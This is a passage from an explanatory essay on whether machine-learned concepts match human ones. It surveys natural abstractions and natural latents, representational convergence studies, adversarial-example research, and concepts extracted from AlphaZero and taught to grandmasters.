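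Minsky also applied sparseness to words. Two people might both call grass "green" and mean different things by it, but one of the meanings would probably be vastly more complicated, so both would have found the simpler one first. Grue is a problem for this argument because the learner's basic words determine which meaning is simpler. People probably share most of these words because they have the same kind of brain, but a machine might start with different ones. Minsky's search also used only one way of writing programs. That matters less for counting, which is easy to express in any ordinary programming language, than for colours or diseases.

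He expected sparseness to fail at some point, because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. He also warned that people are bad at judging which of their concepts are simple. Standing on two feet, for example, feels easy but takes complex machinery in the brain, and some aliens might find it astonishing.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives the world a larger role than Minsky did in settling which concepts a mind forms. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he divides his hypothesis into three claims.

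- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information about the system that matters far away from it.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** a wide variety of minds learn and use roughly the same summaries.

A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but someone who wants to predict the rest of the gearbox needs only the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth thinks chaos is a major reason why such short summaries exist. He imagines balls bouncing in a box without losing energy. Any slight uncertainty about where they started grows with each collision, until nobody can predict where any of them will be. Collisions do not change the number of balls, their total energy or the volume of the box, so these are the only facts that still help with predictions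 much later. Any mind, human or not, would have to use them to make such predictions.

Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical questions. Researchers could simulate a realistic system in detail, calculate what information reaches its distant parts, and check whether the result is short and whether people recognise it. Convergence is more a matter for mathematical proof, though experiments would help to show what to prove. He said in 2021 that even the tools for such tests did not exist yet. *Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of his work, criticised its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Wentworth agreed that several of his key claims lacked theoretical support. He had assumed that the information that survives over a distance would fit into a short summary, but now thought this was arguably false in general.

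### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result about when one mind's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's. They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each learner explains the connection between the parts by a hidden quantity, or "latent", and their latents may differ.

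Suppose the two parts are two batches of 1,000 tosses of a bent coin. Alice's latent, $\Lambda$, is the coin's bias, a 70 percent chance of heads. It has two useful properties, at least approximately.

- **Mediation:** the bias accounts for everything that the batches have in common. For someone who knows it, the first batch gives no further help in predicting the second. In symbols, $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
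- **Redundancy:** either batch alone is enough to work out the bias. About 19 times in 20, a batch will contain between 670 and 730 heads, so the two batches give nearly the same estimate. In symbols, $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$ for each batch, where $H$ is the remaining uncertainty in bits and $\epsilon$ is small.

Wentworth and Lorell call a quantity with both properties a natural latent. The temperature of a gas that has settled in a container is another example. Someone can work out the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas. Once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about one portion by examining another that is far away.

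They prove that if Alice's concept is a natural latent, it can be worked out from Bob's, as long as Bob's satisfies mediation. Mediation requires Bob's latent to contain everything the batches have in common. The bias can be read off from either batch, so Bob's latent must contain it. Bob might think only about how the metal is bent and never about chances, but a 70 percent chance of heads would still follow from his account of the bend.

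Alice can get this guarantee only from a natural latent. Bob could use a complete record of the first batch as his latent, since that accounts for everything the batches share. So for Alice's concept to be recoverable from whatever Bob uses, it must be recoverable from the first batch alone and, by the same reasoning, from the second batch alone.

If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the guarantee. Suppose the coin's bias could be anything, and Alice's concept is just whether heads or tails came up more often in her first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, mostly because some coins are nearly fair. (The result of a fair toss has 1 bit of uncertainty.) Any latent that fully explains the link between the batches therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about Alice's concept.

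Natural latents do not always exist. If each batch were a single toss, Alice could learn little about the bias from either one, and she would have no guarantee. Concepts with many scattered instances are more likely to correspond to natural latents. A botanist could learn what oaks are like from a wood in Poland or from one in Spain, but if only one oak were left in the world, the botanist could learn nothing about anything elsewhere from most of its DNA.

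Even when Bob could work out Alice's concept from his own, he may never do so. If he keeps a record of 1,000 coin tosses, for example, he could estimate the coin's bias by counting the heads, but he may never count them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that minds will often work out such concepts. A natural latent contains only the information needed to explain the connection between observations, so a mind that can pass on only a limited amount of information will tend to use it. This argument is similar to Minsky's point about economics, and it is weaker for a machine with memory to spare.

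The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions also leaves out the hardest cases. The green learner and the grue learner disagree about emeralds first seen in 2030, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case. Comparing their concepts on the stones seen by 2029 would show a perfect match. However, natural latents avoid one difficulty with the simplicity prior. Neither condition depends on description length, so changing a learner's basic words makes no difference.

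### Does the observer choose the summary?

Alice and Bob also have to agree on how to divide what they observe into parts. Some critics of Wentworth think that how an observer does this still depends on the observer's own interests. *Abstractions are not Natural* overlaps heavily with an earlier critique, according to which natural abstractions depend on the observer.

The objection applies even to gases, the standard example of a natural abstraction. To describe a gas by a few large-scale quantities, a physicist has to group its detailed states together, which is called coarse-graining. Suppose a box contains eight molecules. One observer can count only the molecules in each half, finds four in each, and concludes that the gas has settled. Another can count the molecules in each quarter, and finds four, none, four and none. There are 70 ways to arrange the molecules like that but 2,520 ways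 to put two in every quarter, so this observer expects the gas to spread out further. Whether the gas has settled depends on how finely the observer divides the box, and nothing about the molecules determines which division to use.

A defender of natural abstractions can reply that the disagreement is temporary. After enough collisions, the quarters even out and both observers are left with the same few quantities. Wentworth's hypothesis concerns information that still matters far away, so it doesn't require observers to agree about details that soon disappear. Physics also limits which ways of dividing up the world are useful. Causes act on what is nearby, so a "part" made of one molecule from each of five distant cities would be of little use for prediction.

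This reply seems good for observers who work at roughly the same scale, but what counts as "far away" can differ between observers. A machine that sensed and acted within a billionth of a second could use patterns that vanish long before any person could notice them. It might have many concepts for such patterns and little use for the concept of temperature.

There may also be no single set of concepts that is best at every scale. Sunlight makes bright, shifting lines on the bottom of a swimming pool. A theory that treats light as rays correctly predicts where the lines will be, but wrongly predicts that they will be infinitely bright. A theory that treats light as waves gives the right brightness, but physicists still use rays to explain the pattern. If describing the world takes several overlapping theories, a machine could reasonably rely on different ones than people do.

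### Agreement through shared conditions

Minds could also form similar concepts even if the world doesn't settle which ones they form. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins. Both animals have to move fast through water without wasting energy, so they evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors. But the shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same seas without one and look quite different. The post argues that minds will likewise form similar concepts if they have similar data, pressures and aims, but may not if any of these differ.

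The post predicts that visiting aliens who shared only our physics would have concepts of arithmetic, geometry, causes and approximate objects. Every mind has a reason to save memory, and treating an apple as an object, for example, replaces about $10^{25}$ numbers about its atoms with a handful, such as its position and momentum. Aliens who also lived at a scale of metres, seconds and kilograms should have concepts of liquids, containers, tools and perhaps markets. The post predicts concepts of chairs, money and promises only for aliens who had studied Earth or learned from human data. Hu similarly notes that an English speaker can learn the Chinese word for "horse" from one line in a dictionary, but people who had never seen a horse would need a long description.

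Language models learn from human data, so their familiar concepts are weak evidence about a machine that learned from something else. The "Platonic representation hypothesis" draws on findings that stronger models seem to represent things more alike (Quanta Magazine, 2026), but those findings are weak evidence about such a machine for the same reason.

According to the post, agreement that depends on shared conditions can also be superficial. Its example is a photograph of an apple, doctored so that a network labels it a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained networks to give the same answer when they saw an image at several resolutions. The new networks were much harder to fool, and the alterations that did fool them made sense to people. For example, the alteration that turned an elephant into a dinosaur coloured it green and added spikes. The networks' concepts therefore depended on how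 engineers had built the networks as well as on the photographs.

Some readers doubted that this was a real alternative to Wentworth's hypothesis. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and memory, apply to almost every mind. Another, in a comment on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, wrote that the convergent evolution of wings and the physics of flight are two sides of the same phenomenon. Those are fair points, but physics still allows several wing designs, even though it rules out most. Birds, bats and insects all fly with wings that are built quite differently.

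The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about what happens when training changes. If a concept is natural in Wentworth's sense, a machine should keep it when it stops learning from people and starts learning from its own experiments. If people and machines share the concept only because the machines learned from people, they could lose it at exactly that point. (Whether human values are natural abstractions is a further question.)

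### Which concepts minds are likely to share

The case for convergence is strongest for solid objects, liquids, counting and temperature, because these concepts save a lot of memory and evidence for them is almost everywhere. The case is weaker for perceptual concepts that depend on human bodies and habits. The concept "chair" is useful to creatures that sit down to rest, but a machine that had never dealt with people might have no reason to group stools with thrones.

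Del Rivo's claim about theoretical concepts seems right at the frontier of physics and mathematics but too broad elsewhere. Counting and temperature are theoretical too, and a better theory has to agree with an older one wherever the older one made correct predictions. General relativity gives nearly the same answers as Newton's theory when gravity is weak and speeds are low. Wentworth and Lorell point out that scientists can check whether a concept is a natural latent and, if it is, the concept is likely to survive a change of theory. Their theorem may work in only one direction, though. If a human concept is a natural latent, it can be worked out from whatever a machine uses to explain the same things, but the machine's concept can be worked out from the human one only if the machine's concept is also a natural latent. People might therefore be able to give instructions in their own terms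 to a machine whose physics they could not understand.

Divergence looks most likely in specialised concepts. Nothing in the physical world forces a mind to invent the concept of a pawn, and a machine that chose its own subjects could have thousands of concepts that made sense only given what it was doing. Many of them might still be easy to learn. A visitor who knew nothing about chess would be baffled that people treat a lump of wood and a lump of ivory as the same piece, but could learn the rules in an afternoon and understand why.

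## How closely the concepts of trained networks match human ones

Researchers can test some of these predictions on trained networks, because they can query a network millions of times and read every number inside it. The networks they have tested sort everyday things into broad categories much as people do. The reason for this similarity is harder to determine, because nearly all of these networks learned from material that people made.

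### How to compare two minds

One way to compare a network's concepts with a person's is to ask both which things are alike. In an example from *VICE* (2022), a paper on extracting concepts from such judgements, a participant is shown a suit, a flamingo and a car and picks the two most similar. Someone who picks the suit and the car is probably grouping them as manufactured things. Thousands of these choices show which groupings a person relies on. A language model can answer the same questions.

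Researchers can also look inside the network. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, and it usually gives similar inputs similar lists. In a language model, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains, "dog" lies close to "pet" and "furry" and far from "molasses". Nobody can compare the lists for "dog" in two networks directly, because the 500th number in one has nothing to do with the 500th number in the other. But researchers can check whether "dog" has the same neighbours in both. For $n$ items, the overlap between networks $A$ and $B$ is

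$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

where $N_k^A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in network $A$. If the three nearest neighbours of "dog" are wolf, cat and fox in one network and cat, wolf and sofa in the other, the overlap for "dog" is 2/3.

The last method is to look for a particular human concept in the network's activity. A researcher can average the lists for many known foods, do the same for tools and animals, and check whether a new object's list is closest to the right average. If it is, the network has the information needed to tell foods from tools. But the network may never use that information, just as Bob could record every coin toss and never count the heads. This method also finds only the concepts that somebody thought to look for.

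### Sorting 1,854 objects

The largest comparison of the first kind used 1,854 everyday objects, from aardvarks to zucchini. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of them, and people had already judged 4.7 million of these triplets online. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, put a matching set of questions to two AI models. ChatGPT-3.5 read descriptions of the objects, while Google's Gemini Pro Vision saw pictures of them. (Both models are several generations old by now.)

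A program then looked for a small set of dimensions that would explain each system's choices. It gave every object a score of zero or more on each dimension. It calculated the similarity of two objects by multiplying their scores on each dimension and adding up the results. Suppose there are only two dimensions, one for animals and one for manufactured things. A flamingo might score 2 and 0, a car 0 and 2, and a suit 0 and 1. The car and the suit then have a similarity of 2, and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0, so the flamingo is the odd one out. The program had no information about what the dimensions meant, and people labelled them afterwards.

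Du and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because an earlier study had found 66 in people, and further dimensions added little. The matching number is therefore not evidence that models think like people. The content of the dimensions is more informative.

| Found in people and both models | Found only in people | Found only in models |
|---|---|---|
| Animals, food, electronics, transport | White, red, black, tubular, spherical | Vegetables, frozen treats, headwear, livestock |

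None of the dimensions found only in models looks alien. The vegetable and livestock dimensions are narrower versions of the food and animal ones. But the labels may make the dimensions look tidier than they are, because Du and colleagues gave each one a single name, though it reflects several attributes. The human dimensions are untidy too, with labels such as "repetitive or spiky" and "wood-related or brown" in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026).

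ChatGPT's own dimensions predicted 57 percent of its choices, Gemini's predicted 63 percent of its choices, and people's predicted 64 percent of theirs, where guessing would get 33 percent. These figures don't measure how closely the models agree with people.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like conceptual representations emerge from language prediction*, measured agreement more directly. They gave Llama 3, a model trained on text, definitions of objects and used its internal representations to predict which object people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions matched 63.2 percent of the human choices. People are inconsistent on this task, so even a perfect model could match only about 67.7 percent. Llama 3 therefore got 87 percent of the way from guessing to the best possible score, compared with 43 percent for an older method that represents each word by the words that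 appear near it in text. A later version of the study, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), reports that the model diverged from people on dimensions grounded in vision, which is consistent with the colours and shapes in Du's human-only list.

A model's answers can also look more human than its internal workings. Du and colleagues compared the two in Qwen2-VL, a model that handles both pictures and text. The similarities implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.70 with human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the distances between its internal representations had a correlation of 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which handles only text, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) reported a related problem in earlier models. People's concepts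 were much the same whether they listed the features of things or judged triplets, while the models' concepts depended more on the task. Checking a model's concepts by asking it questions may therefore give a more reassuring picture than examining its internal representations.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that different networks are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside it. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine that language and vision models align because "they're both shadows of the same world". On this view, a network that learns enough from either text or pictures should end up with a model of that world.

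Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could handle more tasks were more alike. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and measured how many nearest neighbours each picture shared with its caption. Better language models overlapped more with the vision models. The highest overlap was 0.16, meaning that about 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They left open whether 0.16 shows strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

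"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so training on many tasks leaves networks less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend to settle on simple solutions, which makes complicated alternatives less likely.

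They also proved a result about an idealised world, using a measure of how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1 percent of moments. If they were unrelated, they would coincide in 0.01 percent of moments. If they actually coincide in 0.5 percent, the ratio of actual to expected coincidence is 50. Huh and colleagues showed that some common training methods, given enough data, make the similarity between two representations match this measure, up to a constant. A network trained on pictures and another trained on sentences would then end up with the same similarities.

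The proof requires every event to have exactly one picture and exactly one sentence. Real pictures and sentences do not pair up like this, and they carry different information. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can fully describe watching a total solar eclipse, or that a picture can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and they expect such differences to limit how far networks can converge. They also restrict the hypothesis to systems that are good at many tasks, because a specialist might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. The hypothesis would cover a general intelligence, but it might not cover the specialised concepts that intelligence formed for particular activities.

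### What survived the criticism

Part of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two causes. First, a network that uses thousands of numbers to represent each of a thousand pictures will show some chance resemblance to almost anything, and wider networks show more of it. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer network with a 32-layer one gives 768 chances for a high score by luck.

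To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole search for the best layers, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data usually gave. For one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The networks became more alike in which items were neighbours but not in how far apart the items were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between their results is hard to interpret.

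*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then questioned the evidence from shared neighbours too. In a set of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. Among millions of pictures, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same model of car, so the two matches differ even though both are reasonable. When Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the proportion of neighbours shared between pictures and captions fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections.

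Longer captions improved the match, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. The link between a language model's ability and its closeness to vision models also looked weaker than before. Recent language models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge were not correspondingly closer, although the original trend partly continued on older tests of language prediction and common sense.

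An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance, and agreeing on the ten closest matches among 15 million is a strict test. When Koepke and colleagues instead compared the closest 1 percent of items, agreement held steady as the collection grew. Vision and language models both separate cars from dogs, but they arrange the cars differently. If this holds more widely, a machine with unfamiliar senses might share our broad categories but divide them in ways people would find odd.

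Similar neighbours also do not guarantee that two networks represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose part of a network responds to horses, and also to cows at dusk. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk" and be right every time. If the test pictures include no cows at dusk, comparing neighbours cannot distinguish these two cases. The paper suggests studying how a network uses a representation in actual tasks, which would also help show whether the difference matters.

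### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known example of networks using something that people miss is the photograph altered to fool a network. To find out what the alterations contain, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took a collection of small photographs in ten categories and chose a new label at random for each one. They altered each photograph slightly until a network gave it the new label, then filed it under that label, so a photograph of a dog might be filed under "cat". They then trained a new network on the altered photographs with their new labels.

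To a person, the photographs in the collection would have seemed randomly labelled, so nobody could have learned from them. Yet the new network labelled about 63 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The faint patterns must therefore have carried real information about which photographs show cats.

The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in 2020 that this leaves open whether the patterns are features of the world that science could investigate, even though people find them inscrutable, or artefacts of the way these networks process images. An artefact can still be informative. The bright streak of lens flare in a photograph, for example, is a good sign that the sun was near the edge of the frame, although there was no streak in the sky.

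Later findings make it seem less likely that the patterns reveal a hidden part of reality. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Ang Li and colleagues, 2023) reported that the patterns were far less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture, and concluded that they were closer to shortcuts that suit one style of training. The same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found that people are slightly sensitive to such changes in pictures too. When asked which of two subtly altered pictures looked more like a cat, people picked the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance.

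These results weaken the case for alien concepts in vision, but checking a network is still difficult. Before researchers found these patterns, a network could score very well on every ordinary test while relying partly on information its makers didn't know was there.

### Inheritance or convergence

If a language model groups a car with a suit but not with a flamingo, it may have found a real division in the world (convergence) or picked up the division from people who write as if there were one (inheritance). Most of the evidence that trained networks' concepts match human ones fits both explanations.

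Networks most obviously inherit human concepts from text, but pictures also reflect human habits. People decide what to photograph and what to put in the middle of the frame, and they build cameras to record colours roughly as human eyes see them. Huh and colleagues found that distances between colours came out much the same whether calculated from pictures or from text, and that both roughly matched human perception. But the two sources may agree partly because human vision shaped both the text and the cameras.

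The tests are also biased towards human concepts. All 1,854 objects in Du's study have English names. Xu and colleagues tested whether their model understood a definition by checking whether it produced the word people use, which it did 89 percent of the time when given enough examples. Such a test can detect only concepts that people have a word for.

Convergence between models that learned from different kinds of data should be better evidence because the quirks of a single dataset can't explain it, though overlap between the datasets might. A picture and its caption on Wikipedia are about the same thing by design, as Alexei Efros, one of Koepke's co-authors, told Quanta Magazine. Koepke and colleagues say the broad agreement they found is what one would expect "from overlapping internet data". Huh and colleagues say researchers often want AI to think like people, which could steer the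 field towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

The possibility that models inherit human concepts through language is less of a concern in a study of geometry. In *Computer Vision Models Show Human-Like Sensitivity to Geometric and Topological Concepts*, Wang and Varma tested eight vision models on sets of six images, five of which shared a property such as parallel lines or a hole. They treated the image whose internal representation was least similar to the others as the model's choice of the odd one out.

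| Who or what took the test | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 17% |
| Children aged 3 to 6 in the US | 38% |
| DINOv2, trained on pictures without labels | 49% |
| Mundurucu adults and children in the Amazon, with little or no schooling | 65% |
| Adults in the US | 85% |

DINOv2 was trained only on pictures, yet the kinds of concept that were easy or hard for it closely matched those that were easy or hard for the young children. The correlation was above 0.9, but it rests on only seven groups of concepts, so it could easily be misleading. Models trained on both pictures and captions did worse than DINOv2, and the best scored 38 percent. We would expect captions to help if human language were the source of these concepts. But people still took or chose most of the pictures, and the world they photograph is full of walls, roads and tables with straight edges.

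The influence of everyday human life is weaker still in models of atoms. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a comparison of seven networks that predict how atoms interact. Although different groups built the networks, with different designs and training, they organised atomic environments in very similar ways that preserved trends in the periodic table. This similarity can't come from everyday speech, but such networks usually learn from calculations based on quantum mechanics, so they may reflect the approximations in those calculations and the choice of which materials to study. The study also compares networks with one another, so it provides little evidence about whether a network would form a concept like "tool".

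A direct test would have to vary how much human material a network learns from. Researchers could leave unaimed microphones and radar in a forest and train one set of networks to predict the recordings, then train a second set on what people have written and photographed about the same forest. Both sets should include several network designs, in case networks agree only because engineers built them alike. The test items should be random moments from the recordings rather than a list of nouns. If both sets grouped trees together as people do, that would be good evidence of convergence. If only the second set did, inheritance would be the better explanation. Some chess programs already learn by self-play without human examples, but people invented the game.

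Researchers could also rewrite a model's training text so that one word covers bats and birds and no word covers mammals, while keeping every fact about the animals' bones, milk and young. A model that had only copied its categories from the text would group bats with birds. One that had found the category of mammals on its own would still place bats closer to mice on questions about anatomy.

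## What systems have discovered when learning without human examples

Programs that learn a board game only by self-play come closest to a clean test of premise 3, because any concepts they share with humans cannot have come from human games.

### Move 37

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned partly from human examples. It first learned from the games of human masters, as *The presentation of self in the age of ChatGPT* recounts, and then improved by playing against itself. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where neither Lee nor the commentators expected one. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move.

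Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. Within months it beat, by 89 games to 11, the version of AlphaGo that had just defeated Ke Jie, the world's top player (*How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* gives the score). *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts its Elo rating at 5,185, where no human Go player has passed 3,900. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1,285 points lower would be expected to win about one game in 1,600.

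When researchers replayed human Go games from the last 300 years, they found that the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero matched the human players' choices more and more often as the games became more recent. The match rose steeply after 2017, when such a program became publicly available, and players may have been copying it. But the earlier rise shows that they had been moving slowly towards the machine's style of play before there was a machine to copy. This suggests that Ke Jie was too harsh when he said, after his defeat, that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

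People also learned from the programs. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of players' moves was fairly stable until 2017 and then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. Shin and colleagues compared players who could use the new software with players in the Korean Army, who could not. The army players did not improve significantly. In a 2023 study, Shin's group found that after the programs arrived, moves that were more novel tended to be better.

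Move 37 therefore ranks low on the scale of alienness, as a surprising conclusion in familiar terms. Anyone could see where the stone went, and experts could study why it worked. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that people have called AlphaGo's strategy "alien", but that some of the changes in human openings look less alien in historical context. A player can copy a move without understanding the reason for it, especially in the opening, where the same positions recur. So researchers have to test people on positions they have never seen to find out whether they can acquire a machine's concepts.

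### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by the same method. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined whether it had developed anything like a human understanding of the game. The paper used probes, which are simple formulas that try to estimate a human concept, such as king safety, from the numbers inside the network.

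McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero, which had never seen a human game, for a broad range of human chess concepts and found many of them. None of these was present at the start of training. This is better evidence of convergence than anything from language models, which could have inherited their concepts from text.

But AlphaZero learned in circumstances very similar to those of human players. It had the same board, pieces and goal, and many chess concepts follow almost directly from the rules. Any player who loses when the king is trapped has a reason to track the king's safety. The result therefore fits Wentworth's natural abstractions no better than the rival view that minds agree when they share the same conditions. AlphaZero's network could also contain non-human concepts that nobody probed for.

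Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, think they have seen signs of this. They studied a different kind of chess network, which chooses moves by prediction, without searching ahead. In its early layers, their probes could often detect human concepts such as control of the centre with 80 to 85 percent accuracy. By the fifteenth of its eighteen layers, accuracy had usually dropped to between 50 and 65 percent, where 50 percent is no better than chance. They conclude that the network's thinking becomes alien in its deeper layers.

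That seems too strong. The last layers only have to output a move, so the network might use a human concept to choose the move and then stop representing it. A probe's failure to find a human concept therefore doesn't show that an alien one has replaced it.

### Extracting a concept and teaching it

A better approach is to look for the unfamiliar concepts themselves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this in five steps in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

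1. **Find positions that need late learning.** They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. Whatever separated them was something AlphaZero had learned late in training.
2. **Compare a good plan with a worse one.** AlphaZero searches ahead before it moves. For each position, they recorded the network's internal numbers along the line of play it chose and along lines it rejected.
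3. **Find what sets the good plan apart.** A program looked for a list of weights, $v$, that gave the chosen line at least as high a score as the rejected one at every step, while using as few of the network's numbers as possible.
4. **Check that another network can learn it.** They found more positions where the same weights singled out the best plan. They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This step eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
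5. **Check that it is new.** They tried to rebuild $v$ from patterns in grandmasters' games and then from patterns in AlphaZero's own games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1 percent of those left.

For step 3, suppose the network has only three internal numbers. At the same point in each line, they are (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 1, 4) in the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the chosen line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 1, so the second number might represent whatever led AlphaZero to choose its plan. If the same weights work in many positions, they may capture a general idea. About 175 out of 10,000 candidates would pass both checks.

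In one of the resulting puzzles, a grandmaster brought a bishop out to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, which tempted Black to chase it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had picked. The detour weakened the defences around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward, though it looks like a wasted move. A few moves later, AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop, even though players usually value a queen at nine points and those two pieces at six. The sacrifice works, but it would lose if the pawn had not moved.

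Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's answers, and solved a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or an explanation for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
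| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Cappelen and Dever had suggested that people might learn a machine's category from examples when they could not define it, and this is the closest thing to a test of that idea.

The trial was small, and it didn't establish what the grandmasters learned. All the puzzles had counterintuitive answers, so the grandmasters may have learned only to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think players this strong look for odd moves anyway. A second group of grandmasters, who studied AlphaZero's play in randomly chosen positions, would have helped to settle the question. The researchers did make that comparison with the student networks, which improved much more from studying positions that shared a concept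 than from studying random ones.

The researchers also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a given concept have in common. Each puzzle combines ideas that chess players already know, such as provoking a weakness, in a way that one grandmaster called "not natural". People can partly learn to apply these concepts, but nobody has a good definition of them, so they are harder to explain than move 37 and close to the unknown factor in the lifespan case.

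This method cannot show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that no person could learn. Step 4 discarded everything that a weaker network could not learn from a few examples. Much of that was probably useless or applied to a single position, but the step would also have discarded any concept that was both valuable and very hard to teach.

### Problems a language model sets itself

Self-play is easy to arrange in a game with two sides. *Absolute Zero* (2025) adapts it to language models by having one model both write and solve programming problems. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might add up the distinct numbers in a list, so the input 3, 3, 5 gives the output 8. The model can practise three kinds of reasoning on such a problem.

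- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, work out the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that would produce it.
- **Induction:** given several inputs and outputs, write the program.

A computer runs each proposed program to check that it works, is safe and always gives the same output for the same input. No person has to write the problems or mark the answers.

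The paper's subtitle describes this as self-play "with zero data", which is true only of the self-play stage. The procedure begins with a language model already trained on human text, which usually includes a lot of code. Without that code, the model could hardly write a valid program at the start. In this respect the system is more like AlphaGo, which began with human games, than AlphaGo Zero.

The problems the model generates are not alien either, because they are programs in a language that people designed, and anyone who knows the language can read them. People also fixed the three kinds of problem in advance, so the model creates its own problems only within those kinds.

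### Mathematics that few people can follow

AI systems that prove new theorems have usually learned from human mathematics, so they are weak evidence about what a mind would come up with alone. They are much better evidence on premise 4, because some now produce work that experts struggle to read.

Not long ago, claims that AI had made mathematical discoveries were hard to take seriously. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. But Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

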